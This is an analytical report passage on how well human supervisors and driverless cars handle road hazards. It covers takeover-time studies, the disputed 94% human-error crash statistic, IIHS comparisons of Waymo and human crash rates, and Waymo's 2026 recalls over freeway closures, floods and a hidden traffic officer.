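The 28% is not a crash rate for real traffic. The obstacles were soft, and some drivers said afterwards that hitting one in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous. Nobody drove the same route without automation, so we don't know how many would have hit the obstacle anyway. Pipkorn and colleagues also found that only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed, but drivers rated their trust after the event, when it was a natural explanation for having done nothing. Still, the researchers had told the drivers that they were responsible and had made sure most were watching the road. An owner who has used such a car for months without trouble may well expect even more of it.

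### How long it takes to resume control

Takeover time is how long a person takes to resume control by braking, steering or pressing a button after an alert or critical event begins. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 36 metres. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because people take longer to respond when more time is available.

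The table shows how much different conditions changed the average within the same study.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Any alert, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
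| Alert with sound or vibration, compared with a visual one only* | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Driver can anticipate the alert, compared with no clue* | 0.54 seconds faster |

\* Based on five or fewer studies.

In most of these experiments, the car prompted the driver to take over, which made the supervisor's job easier. Of the 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected, 486 came from conditions with such a prompt. The car may never give one for a hazard outside its model.

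The averages also leave out anyone who never responded, such as a driver who hits a garbage bag without touching the wheel. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on the slowest responses rather than the average, and that a fast takeover can still be bad if the driver brakes or swerves violently. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) reviews later research and notes that drivers with more time generally take over more slowly but perform better. Louw (2016) advises that an automated car should direct the driver's attention to a hazard at least six seconds before a potential crash. At 30 mph, the car covers about 80 metres in that time, and there may be no visible sign of a child behind a parked car from that far away.

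People sometimes seem unable to take over in time. In the simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), a Level 2 system reached its limit in a bend, and all 32 drivers crossed into the oncoming lane. Part of the delay was the time they needed to get their hands back on the wheel. The study recommends reconsidering what is legally expected of a supervising driver.

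### Seeing the pedestrian and waiting

False trust in the car cannot easily explain the newest results. Lee and colleagues told 48 drivers that their simulated Level 2 car could not detect or respond to any hazard. Each person made four drives of about nine minutes through a town at 30 mph, two by day and two after dark. They drove manually in two of the drives and supervised with their hands off the wheel in the other two. An event occurred about once a minute, so drivers had no long uneventful stretch in which to lose concentration.

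Eye-tracking glasses showed that automation did not delay detection. In five of the six types of event, supervisors and manual drivers first looked at the hazard at about the same time, and in the sixth the supervisors looked earlier. Supervisors were, however, slower to act. When a pedestrian crossed from the left, manual drivers typically braked or steered about 0.6 seconds before the crossing began, while supervisors did so about 0.4 seconds after. At 30 mph, a car travels 13 metres in that extra second.

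In other events, a pedestrian walked towards the road but stopped half a metre from its edge. Supervisors were much less likely than manual drivers to react to these pedestrians. After dark, manual drivers' odds of reacting were about 5 times those of supervisors when the pedestrian came from the left, and about 14 times when the pedestrian came from the right, although both estimates are very uncertain. Nobody could know in advance that these pedestrians would stop, so a driver who slowed down for one was anticipating a hazard, as a driver who slows down for a ball does, even though no reaction turned out to be needed.

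Automation is therefore especially likely to weaken anticipation. A driver with a vague suspicion can ease off the accelerator, but a supervisor has to override a car that has so far driven safely, and may feel foolish if no child appears. Lee and colleagues probably strengthened that reluctance by requiring people to keep the automation on as much as possible. Owners who have paid for automation have a similar but weaker incentive to keep it on.

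### Can alerts, training or shared control solve the problem?

The evidence supports part of the optimistic view that these experiments show poor design, which engineers can improve, rather than a limit of human ability.

Attention reminders keep people's eyes on the road. The second experiment by Victor and colleagues combined reminders with the short manual. No driver looked away for more than eight seconds, compared with more than a third in the first experiment. Yet 5 of the 16 drivers still hit the garbage bag, and all five were looking ahead during the last five seconds. Alerts about the hazard itself would be more useful, but they depend on the car detecting it. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a crash in which an assisted car hit a work vehicle in a temporary construction zone without giving any warning, despite the cones,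 signs and tail lights.

According to Zhang and colleagues, practice makes drivers about a second faster on their second takeover. This is one of the largest effects in their analysis, but part of it may come from drivers having just learned that the car can fail, and that part could wear off over months of trouble-free driving. Experiencing one failure does not always prepare people for another. Halfway through the second test-track experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, about a third of the group hit the bag.

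People who know a particular machine's faults may do better. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* collects drivers' own accounts of taking over from assisted cars. In one, the driver braked when a car using Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta accelerated towards a moving train, which it had displayed as a line of trucks. Another driver suspected that the car would steer into a woman waiting at a crossing, and says that it did so when the light changed. These drivers combined an ordinary understanding of trains and pedestrians with a healthy distrust of the software. Their accounts show that supervisors can catch strange errors, but not how often, because people who failed to notice a hazard have no takeover to describe. In a third account, the driver had not seen an object in the road until a passenger pointed it out.

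Shared control is meant to keep the driver physically involved. Pipkorn and colleagues report that its simplest form, a rule that drivers keep their hands on the wheel, made no difference to how drivers responded in the test-track experiments. Victor and colleagues therefore recommend that a car either operate without the driver's help or make it unmistakable that the driver must share control throughout. Their experiments did not test a car that required continuous steering, so a stronger form of shared control might work better than just keeping hands on the wheel.

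A carmaker can also reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the software intervenes only when a crash seems imminent, as automatic emergency braking does. The driver can then slow down for a ball without overruling anything. But software can raise false alarms. In a second scenario in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, the emergency braking system stopped the car for no reason, and 25 of the 32 drivers failed to override it with the accelerator. Half of the 32 had received information like that in a car's manual, so at least nine of those who failed had been told about the system beforehand.

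## Crash statistics and the share blamed on human error

People in experiments know they are being studied, whereas crash records cover people driving as they normally do. The best-known figure from those records is the 94% of crashes attributed to human error, but the agency that produced it warned against reading it as a statement about causes. The figure also covers only crashes, so it leaves out every hazard that a driver dealt with safely. It therefore doesn't show that relying on people for the hazards that machines miss would be a mistake.

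### Where the 94% comes from

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated thousands of crashes between 2005 and 2007. Its report to Congress, *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), describes how researchers monitored police and ambulance radio and tried to reach each crash before anyone cleared the scene. They interviewed drivers and witnesses, examined the vehicles and the road, and recorded at least 600 items of information. The survey included a crash only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, emergency medical services responded, and at least one car or other light vehicle needed a tow.

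For each crash, the researchers normally chose one critical reason, which is often the last failure before the crash. The 94% figure comes from a two-page summary, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015). It covers 5,470 crashes, weighted to represent about 2,189,000 nationwide.

| Critical reason | Share of driver-assigned crashes | Share of all crashes |
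|---|---|---|
| Driver: recognition error, such as distraction or failing to look | 41% | 39% |
| Driver: decision error, such as driving too fast for the conditions | 33% | 31% |
| Driver: performance error, such as overcorrecting | 11% | 10% |
| Driver: non-performance error, such as falling asleep | 7% | 7% |
| Driver: other | 8% | 7% |
| Vehicle | – | 2% |
| Environment | – | 2% |
| Unknown | – | 2% |

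The first column gives the percentages that people usually quote, which are shares of the 94%. Recognition errors, listed at 41%, were therefore the critical reason in about 39% of all crashes.

NHTSA states that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and does not assign fault. Two cases in the 2008 report show why this matters. In the first, a pickup truck lost control in heavy rain while trying to pass a minivan. Its rear tyres had only 1/32 of an inch of tread left. The researchers noted the tyres as an associated factor but recorded the critical reason as the driver's decision to go too fast for the conditions. A tyre inspector might have chosen the tyres instead. In the second, a driver went through a stop sign completely covered by leaves and branches, and the researchers assigned the critical reason to the road.

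### How a critical reason became a cause

The 2008 report did not give an overall percentage for drivers, although its totals work out to 93%. In *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, Bryant Walker Smith writes that NHTSA probably left the figure out on purpose. He says several NHTSA officials told him they deliberately avoid any reference to causation.

State agencies and the US Department of Transportation were less careful. They began to describe 94% of serious crashes as "due to human error", often when promoting automated vehicles, according to TTNews' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. NHTSA's website did the same. Calling the crashes "serious" is also an exaggeration, because nearly half of the drivers in the survey were unhurt.

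In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, called the statistic dangerous and asked the department to stop using it. She argued that it relieves everyone except the driver of responsibility for safety, including road designers and regulators. NHTSA removed the statistic from its materials within days. In an interview for Streetsblog USA's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’*, Homendy added that driverless-car companies had used the number to claim that their cars would simply fix the problem.

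Homendy did not offer a better number, and earlier studies had produced similar ones. Smith lists three:

- A US study from 1979 found that human errors and deficiencies were a definite or probable cause of 90–93% of the crashes it examined.
- A British study from 1980 put driver error, pedestrian error or impairment as the main contributory factor in 95%.
- A US study from 2001 found that a driver's behaviour had caused or contributed to 99%.

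Homendy's own agency, the NTSB, often blames people too. Visual Expert, a consultant's website, cites a 2009 review of 27 NTSB investigations, 26 of which identified a human as the cause. The site takes this as evidence that safety organisations greatly overestimate the human contribution.

The studies counted different things, so their agreement is weaker than it looks. Some of the agreement also arises because every ordinary car has a driver, and an investigator can nearly always think of something the driver might have done to avoid the crash, such as slowing down earlier. This makes the percentage of crashes blamed on human error high whether or not people drive well.

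### The hazards that never became crashes

Investigators go only to crashes, so the survey leaves out cases where a driver saw a cyclist in time and braked. It can estimate the share of crashes in which the last failure before the crash was the driver's. The argument about common sense depends instead on how often drivers cope when a hazard appears.

Between 2021 and 2024, drivers in four US cities had 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles on ordinary streets. Nobody counts the hazards that don't lead to crashes, but if drivers met 1,000 hazards per million miles, an invented figure, they would have handled about 996 of them, or 99.6%. That percentage would be the same even if investigators blamed a driver for every crash.

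The answer depends on the invented hazard rate, but a rate ten times lower or higher would still not support the popular reading of the 94% figure. With 100 hazards per million miles, drivers would have handled about 96% of them, and with 10,000, 99.96%. Many crashes go unreported, but if the true crash rate were twice as high, drivers facing 1,000 hazards per million miles would still have handled 99.2%.

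The 99.6% doesn't prove that people have good common sense either. Suppose one of the 1,000 hazards is strange, such as an improvised road closure, and drivers crash in half of those cases. They would average 0.5 crashes per million miles from strange hazards and about 3.6 from ordinary ones. The total would be the same if they handled every strange hazard perfectly and had all 4.06 crashes on ordinary ones. Like the 94%, an overall success rate almost entirely measures ordinary driving.

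For each crash in the 2008 report, the researchers also recorded the event that made the collision unavoidable. In 36% of crashes, a vehicle was turning or crossing at a junction, and in 22% it went off the edge of the road. An object or animal was the critical event in only 1.4%, or 72 of the crashes investigated, and this category presumably includes deer as well as unusual obstacles such as a sofa. Such obstacles may be rare, or drivers may be good at avoiding them, but the survey doesn't show which.

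Its more detailed categories mostly describe familiar situations in which somebody wasn't looking properly. The largest was "inadequate surveillance", where a driver failed to look or looked without seeing, at 20% of driver-assigned crashes. Distraction inside the vehicle accounted for another 11%. A further 4.5% involved a false assumption about what somebody else would do, which is closer to a failure of common sense.

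### Which human errors would automation have to avoid?

Even if human error did cause 94% of crashes, a machine would not necessarily prevent them, because it might make some of the same errors. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) tested this idea using data from the same survey. They worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers.

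They reviewed more than 5,000 of the crashes and sorted the drivers' contributions into five types, allowing more than one per crash. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains the types. Perceiving errors include distraction and recognising a hazard too late. Predicting errors include misjudging a gap or what another road user will do. Planning errors include speeding and following too closely, and execution errors include a badly chosen swerve. Incapacitation covers alcohol, drugs, illness and falling asleep.

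The researchers then imagined that every vehicle drove itself, with perfect sensors and systems that never malfunctioned. Such vehicles would prevent the 23% of crashes that involved only perceiving errors and the 10% that involved incapacitation, but the other 67% could still happen. Planning errors contributed to 41% of all crashes, execution errors to 23% and predicting errors to 17%, and some crashes involved more than one of these.

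NHTSA's researchers had named a recognition error as the critical reason in about 39% of crashes, while another analysis found that only 23% involved perceiving errors alone. The two analyses used different categories, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that many drivers who noticed a hazard too late had also made some other mistake, such as going too fast. Better perception alone, whether human or artificial, might not have prevented those crashes.

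The 67% figure applies only if designers build cars that take the same risks as people, but they can program a car to keep to the speed limit. Driving Vision News reports that companies working on self-driving vehicles disagreed with the analysis for roughly this reason, saying that their cars could prevent crashes with a much wider range of causes. Their objection is strong for speeding and illegal manoeuvres but weaker for prediction errors, since nobody can program a car simply to be right about what a pedestrian will do.

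In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues cite several studies that put the share of crashes caused by overt errors, such as drunk driving and speeding, nearer to 50% than 94%. Many of the other crashes happen because drivers lack information. For example, a driver turning left across traffic may not see an oncoming car behind a queue of other vehicles. In one such case, they calculate that a driverless car would have to wait more than three minutes to make the turn as safely as a human driver does. Human drivers must be using some information or judgement that their model lacks, or benefiting from the caution of others.

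### Waymo's crash rate and the human one

These studies considered hypothetical driverless cars. In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint from July, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared the crashes of real driverless cars with those of human drivers. They calculated crash rates only for Waymo because no other major robotaxi operator voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*.

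The main difficulty was that companies had to report almost any contact, including minor scrapes, while people report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents involving several companies. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, had a person driving, or weren't crashes, along with two that had incomplete descriptions, which left 736.

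The three researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They counted the 159 crashes (22%) for which they answered "yes" or "maybe". Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver on board.

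| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| Total | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

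The Austin result is based on two crashes, and with one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% below the human rate. Waymo and human drivers also divided their miles differently among the cities, which could distort the overall comparison. If human drivers had divided their miles as Waymo did, their overall rate would have been about 3.84, and Waymo's would still have been 67% lower.

Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often, although the second difference could be due to chance. Waymo had one reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, which are too few to show much. Nobody died in any of its crashes, but human drivers would be involved in only about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence.

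### How much depends on the researchers' judgement?

The crash rate depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes. Counting them all would give a rate of about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, but would compare minor scrapes with crashes serious enough for people to call the police. Counting only the definite "yes" answers would give 0.5 per million miles, 88% below the human rate.

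For Waymo's true rate to equal the human one, the researchers would have had to exclude about 139 reportable crashes by mistake, or 45% of all those they excluded, which seems unlikely. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the federal data and found them for 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. If the 16% also applied to Waymo's driverless cars, and every one of those crashes should have counted, Waymo's rate would rise to about 2.3, still below the human rate.

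Other limitations are harder to quantify. The preprint has not yet passed peer review. It excludes freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate at the time. The human data for San Francisco also cover Oakland and other places outside Waymo's area. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people who could be injured. The data stop at the end of 2024 and so exclude the incidents of 2026, including one in which a Waymo car struck a child in a school zone.

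The choice of human benchmark matters more for the argument about common sense. The human rate of 4.06 includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend this as a measure of how people actually drive, rather than how well they could. This is the right comparison for deciding whether robotaxis make a city safer. But a person who knows that children chase balls can still crash while drunk, and such crashes raise the human rate without showing how well that person can interpret a strange scene.

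Waymo's crash rate also does not measure what software can do without people, because the company uses remote assistance. A person may have advised the software about an odd scene during some of the miles counted as driverless, but the crash data do not show how many.

Waymo's own figures cover many more miles and show a similar pattern. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. In its latest analysis, which covers more than 270 million miles to the end of June 2026, it reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse.

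Waymo has an interest in the result, but it is reassuring that IIHS found almost the same percentage reduction using a different human benchmark. Waymo says the 82% amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 1,026, or 3.8 per million miles, compared with 1.49 in the IIHS study. The gap may be partly because Waymo's researchers added estimates of unreported crashes, whereas IIHS left them out.

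### Fewer crashes overall, more in rare scenes

A crash rate per mile averages over very different situations. Shetty and colleagues estimated that, on one stretch of road in California, a human driver was 26 times as likely to crash during a left turn as during a lane change. The most dangerous junction for left turns was about a hundred times as risky as the safest. A fleet could therefore lower its crash rate by choosing routes with fewer left turns, without driving any better.

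The same averaging can hide poor performance in strange scenes. The totals below come from the IIHS study, but the split is invented. It assumes that a car meets two strange scenes per million miles, and that people crash in 2% of them and driverless cars in 20%.

| Crashes per million miles | Ordinary driving | Strange scenes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 4.02 | 0.04 | 4.06 |
| Driverless cars | 0.88 | 0.40 | 1.28 |

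Here the driverless cars are ten times as likely as people to crash in a strange scene, yet they crash 68% less often overall. Their advantage in ordinary driving is so large that even if they crashed in every strange scene they met, their total would be 2.88, still well below the human rate.

On these invented rates, a person who handled strange scenes as well as an ordinary driver would prevent 0.36 crashes per million miles, or 28% of the crashes driverless cars still have. This would be a good reason to keep people involved, provided they could step in soon enough. But the real split might be quite different, and driverless cars might even do better than people in strange scenes. Over 50 million miles, the invented rates would produce 20 driverless crashes in strange scenes, compared with two for human drivers. A researcher could find such a difference by sorting crashes by how unusual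 the scene was. Teoh and colleagues sorted them by type of collision, such as head-on or sideswipe, which was enough for their purpose.

People disagree about how much harm from driverless cars a lower overall number of casualties should excuse. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that the standard must be "progress, not perfection", as it was for seat belts and airbags. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier presents the opposing argument that a drug company whose trial harms a patient cannot escape the rules by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. He finds both arguments compelling. The comparison with drugs is strongest when the people harmed differ from the people saved, as they would if driverless cars protected thousands of ordinary road users but were unusually dangerous to anyone standing behind an unusual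 obstacle, such as two wheelie bins and a plank.

Crash rates leave out some failures in strange scenes. Teoh and colleagues reasonably did not count running over small road debris as a crash, but a car that runs over debris may have failed to recognise it. Smart Cities Dive also mentions Waymo cars that drove into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and got in the way of emergency vehicles, all of which a car can do without hitting anyone.

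## Incident reports on driverless cars in floods, road closures and near a school

There is no public evidence that a formal shield of the kind described earlier controls Waymo's driverless cars. Their software surely includes safety checks, but nobody outside the company knows whether engineers computed any of them from a world model and a safety specification. The company's 2026 incidents are therefore evidence about how a machine assesses difficult scenes, and they apply to shields only by analogy.

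### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began running robotaxis on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The first known problems with closures came the following spring in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past signs for a closed ramp and into construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on how its cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo described these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026).

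Waymo paused freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It said the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car might identify the cones correctly but still drive between them because it rates another hazard, such as a merging lorry, as more dangerous. A shield could make a similar mistake if its model included construction zones but underestimated the risk of entering one. Waymo joined the two reasons with "and/or", so the recall doesn't show how many of the seven cars failed in each way.

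Road crews had marked these closures with standard cones and signs, and the Phoenix work was scheduled. The events therefore give little support to the claim that people are needed for hazards nobody could list. They are better evidence that software can mishandle a hazard its designers knew about.

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car whenever it might be inside one. The company also enabled its remote staff to do more to help a car that had already entered a construction zone. Waymo told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on 25 June, but Engadget dates the return to July.

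The problem recurred in the autumn. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, another car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The car briefly drove on the shoulder to get past, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, writes that an officer then swerved in front of the car to make it slow down.

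A traffic break is a better test of common sense than a row of cones, because a car may have plenty of room to pass and could do so carefully without hitting anyone. Most people who had never seen a traffic break would still guess that the police wanted them to stay behind. It is unclear why Waymo's car tried to pass. If the software treated the patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles, it represented them accurately but did not account for their purpose, as a shield would do with the residents' wheelie bins.

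California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting on 11 November, and the ban became public on 17 November. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that a DMV spokesman called the cars' freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. Waymo also stopped offering freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The California ban will last until the company shows it has corrected the problem.

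On 19 November Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, this time covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It reported eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, which presumably include the three near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that the company made a change on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November. According to Rivers, the only remedy at the end of the month was still to keep the cars off freeways.

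The two freeway recalls describe 24 incidents, 18 of which happened on just four days. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next car to reach it probably will too. Human drivers differ more from one another, so one driver's mistake at a closure is weaker evidence of what the next driver will do. A fleet operator can warn every car as soon as the first one goes wrong, but seven cars still drove into freeway closures on 18 May.

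### A police officer hidden by traffic

Waymo's second recall of 19 November concerned a collision in May at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car stopped completely when the officer signalled it to. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. Once they had cleared the junction, the car moved off without permission and collided with another vehicle that came from behind the obstruction. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo said the software did not retain the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. Waymo has identified no other collision with this cause.

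Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a federal report of what is probably the same crash, in Austin. The car was travelling at 8 mph, and nobody reported an injury.

An adult at that junction would know, almost without thinking, that an officer behind a van is still there and that an order to stop holds until the officer changes it. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said after the freeway ban that automated cars can identify everything on a roadway but often cannot understand context. He also said the data show them to be safer than human drivers.

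In this case, the missing context was a single fact that software can store. Waymo finished its update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The shield that Carr and colleagues designed for agents with a limited view would also have handled the hidden officer, but only if its engineers had included officers' instructions in the model. Someone at Waymo worked out what was missing only after a crash.

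### Driving into floodwater, and stopping in front of it

On 20 April an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow for a flooded lane without stopping. These details come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), except for the name of the city, which comes from Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

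This car detected the water but responded wrongly. Slowing down would have been right for a puddle, but the only safe action in deep water was to stop.

Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood, rather than to improve the cars' judgement. It began doing this on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes. Another car still drove into a flooded street in Atlanta in May. Waymo paused service there and in four Texas cities that month, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*.

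In November, cars in San Francisco had the opposite problem. On the 18th, the centre of the city received 58.7 mm of rain, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Water came up through manhole covers on Oak Street and flooded two lanes. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still open to other drivers, according to Barmann's *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026). The mayor counted at least five Waymo cars stranded in flooded streets. One passenger waited at a flooded junction for half an hour before the company's staff remotely moved her car into the right-hand lane.

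Some of the five cars may have stopped as a precaution, while others may have broken down in the water. Stopping as a precaution was much safer than what the San Antonio car did, but it held up traffic during an emergency. If a company made its cars quicker to stop for water, fewer would drive into dangerous floods but more would block traffic unnecessarily, and making them slower to stop would have the opposite effect. To reduce both errors, the cars would need a better estimate of the water's depth.

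People don't reliably estimate it well either. The US National Weather Service warns that a foot of rushing water can carry away most cars. It also cites a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention finding that more than half of flood-related drownings happen when someone drives into hazardous floodwater. Some of those drivers may not have seen the water in the dark, but many must have seen it and thought they could get through, the same error as in San Antonio, despite a lifetime's experience of water.

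This figure has the same weakness as the 94% of crashes attributed to drivers, because it leaves out everyone who turned round. We can't use it to judge whether a person is more or less likely than a Waymo car to drive into a given flood. But it does show that floods are a poor example to support the claim that common sense reliably catches what a machine misses.

People did help in San Francisco by acting on the forecast. When more storms approached, the mayor's office spent several days in talks with Waymo, and the company suspended its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Suspending service in advance meant that no one had to judge the depth of a particular puddle in two seconds, but it works only for floods that can be forecast, not for those caused by a burst water main.

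### Counting failures without counting successes

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic signals. Waymo cars blocked streets and junctions, and the company paused its service. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had driven through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But the cars sometimes send requests for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and there were so many requests at once that the replies came late.

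By that explanation, the robotaxis blocking junctions may have understood the dark signals well enough and been waiting for a person. A driver stuck behind one would naturally conclude that the software didn't understand the signals. Most incident reports lack a count of successes like the 7,000 here, but that figure comes from Waymo and is hard to use without a matching count of the times its cars got stuck.

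For the freeway incidents, there is no figure for how many closed lanes the cars encountered. Waymo reported 11 cars in closed lanes over the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. That would be an alarming failure rate of 1% if its cars encountered 1,100 closed lanes in that time, but 0.01% if they encountered 110,000. Without this figure, it is also impossible to tell whether the summer's software update helped. The cars had 13 reported incidents in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but the number of closures they passed could have changed a great deal.

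Comparing driverless cars with people would require the same information about human drivers. Somebody could film a few dozen freeway closures at night and count what share of passing human-driven cars enter the closed lanes. Without such a study, it is easy to assume that people never do it. The argument about common sense depends on this comparison, but the DMV's decision did not, since a regulator can reasonably act on repeated incursions near road workers before anyone has worked out a rate.

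A much larger collection of incidents has the same gap. A June 2026 CNN analysis, summarised in a CNN report carried by Scripps News, found hundreds of cases in which robotaxis had allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles that people handle by instinct. Cars had run red lights, driven into oncoming traffic and active crime scenes, ignored emergency road closures and come within inches of pedestrians who were crossing lawfully. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated incidents and that the overwhelming majority of its rides are smooth and uneventful.

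Both statements could be true. Waymo's cars had covered about 270 million miles by the end of that June. If CNN had found, say, 500 incidents across all of those miles, the rate would have been about two per million miles. The true rate could be much higher, because journalists can count only the incidents that someone has seen and reported. People also run red lights, but a human driver who does so rarely makes the news, and no company has to explain it to a regulator.

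The variety of CNN's incidents is more informative than their number. Driving through a police standoff is much harder to prevent with a rule than running a red light, because a crime scene may have no standard markings, while red lights are among the first things any designer would put in a model. Even one confirmed standoff case shows that the software can fail to recognise a situation most adults would recognise at once. Much of CNN's list, however, describes ordinary driving errors such as running a red light, which people make too.

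Crash totals can mislead even when they are accurate. *California to Waymo* (2026), an article in the truck drivers' magazine Land Line, reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 crashes (nearly 94%) recorded on California's dashboard of autonomous-vehicle crashes in 2026, up to 19 November. But Waymo runs by far the largest robotaxi service in the state, so it would have most of the crashes even if its cars were the safest on the road.

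### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. According to NHTSA, there were other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles nearby. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) reports that the child's injuries were minor. Apart from the absence of a ball, this is close to the classic scene in which a child is out of sight but several clues suggest one might appear.

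Waymo says its car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. It also says a peer-reviewed model shows that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car's quick reaction made the impact much less severe.

The model appears to be Waymo's NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents a sober driver who never looks away from the danger, a higher standard than many real drivers meet. Researchers reconstruct the scene with this driver in place of the real car, then estimate when the driver would respond, using Engström and colleagues' account of response timing. They then assume typical human braking and calculate the speed at impact.

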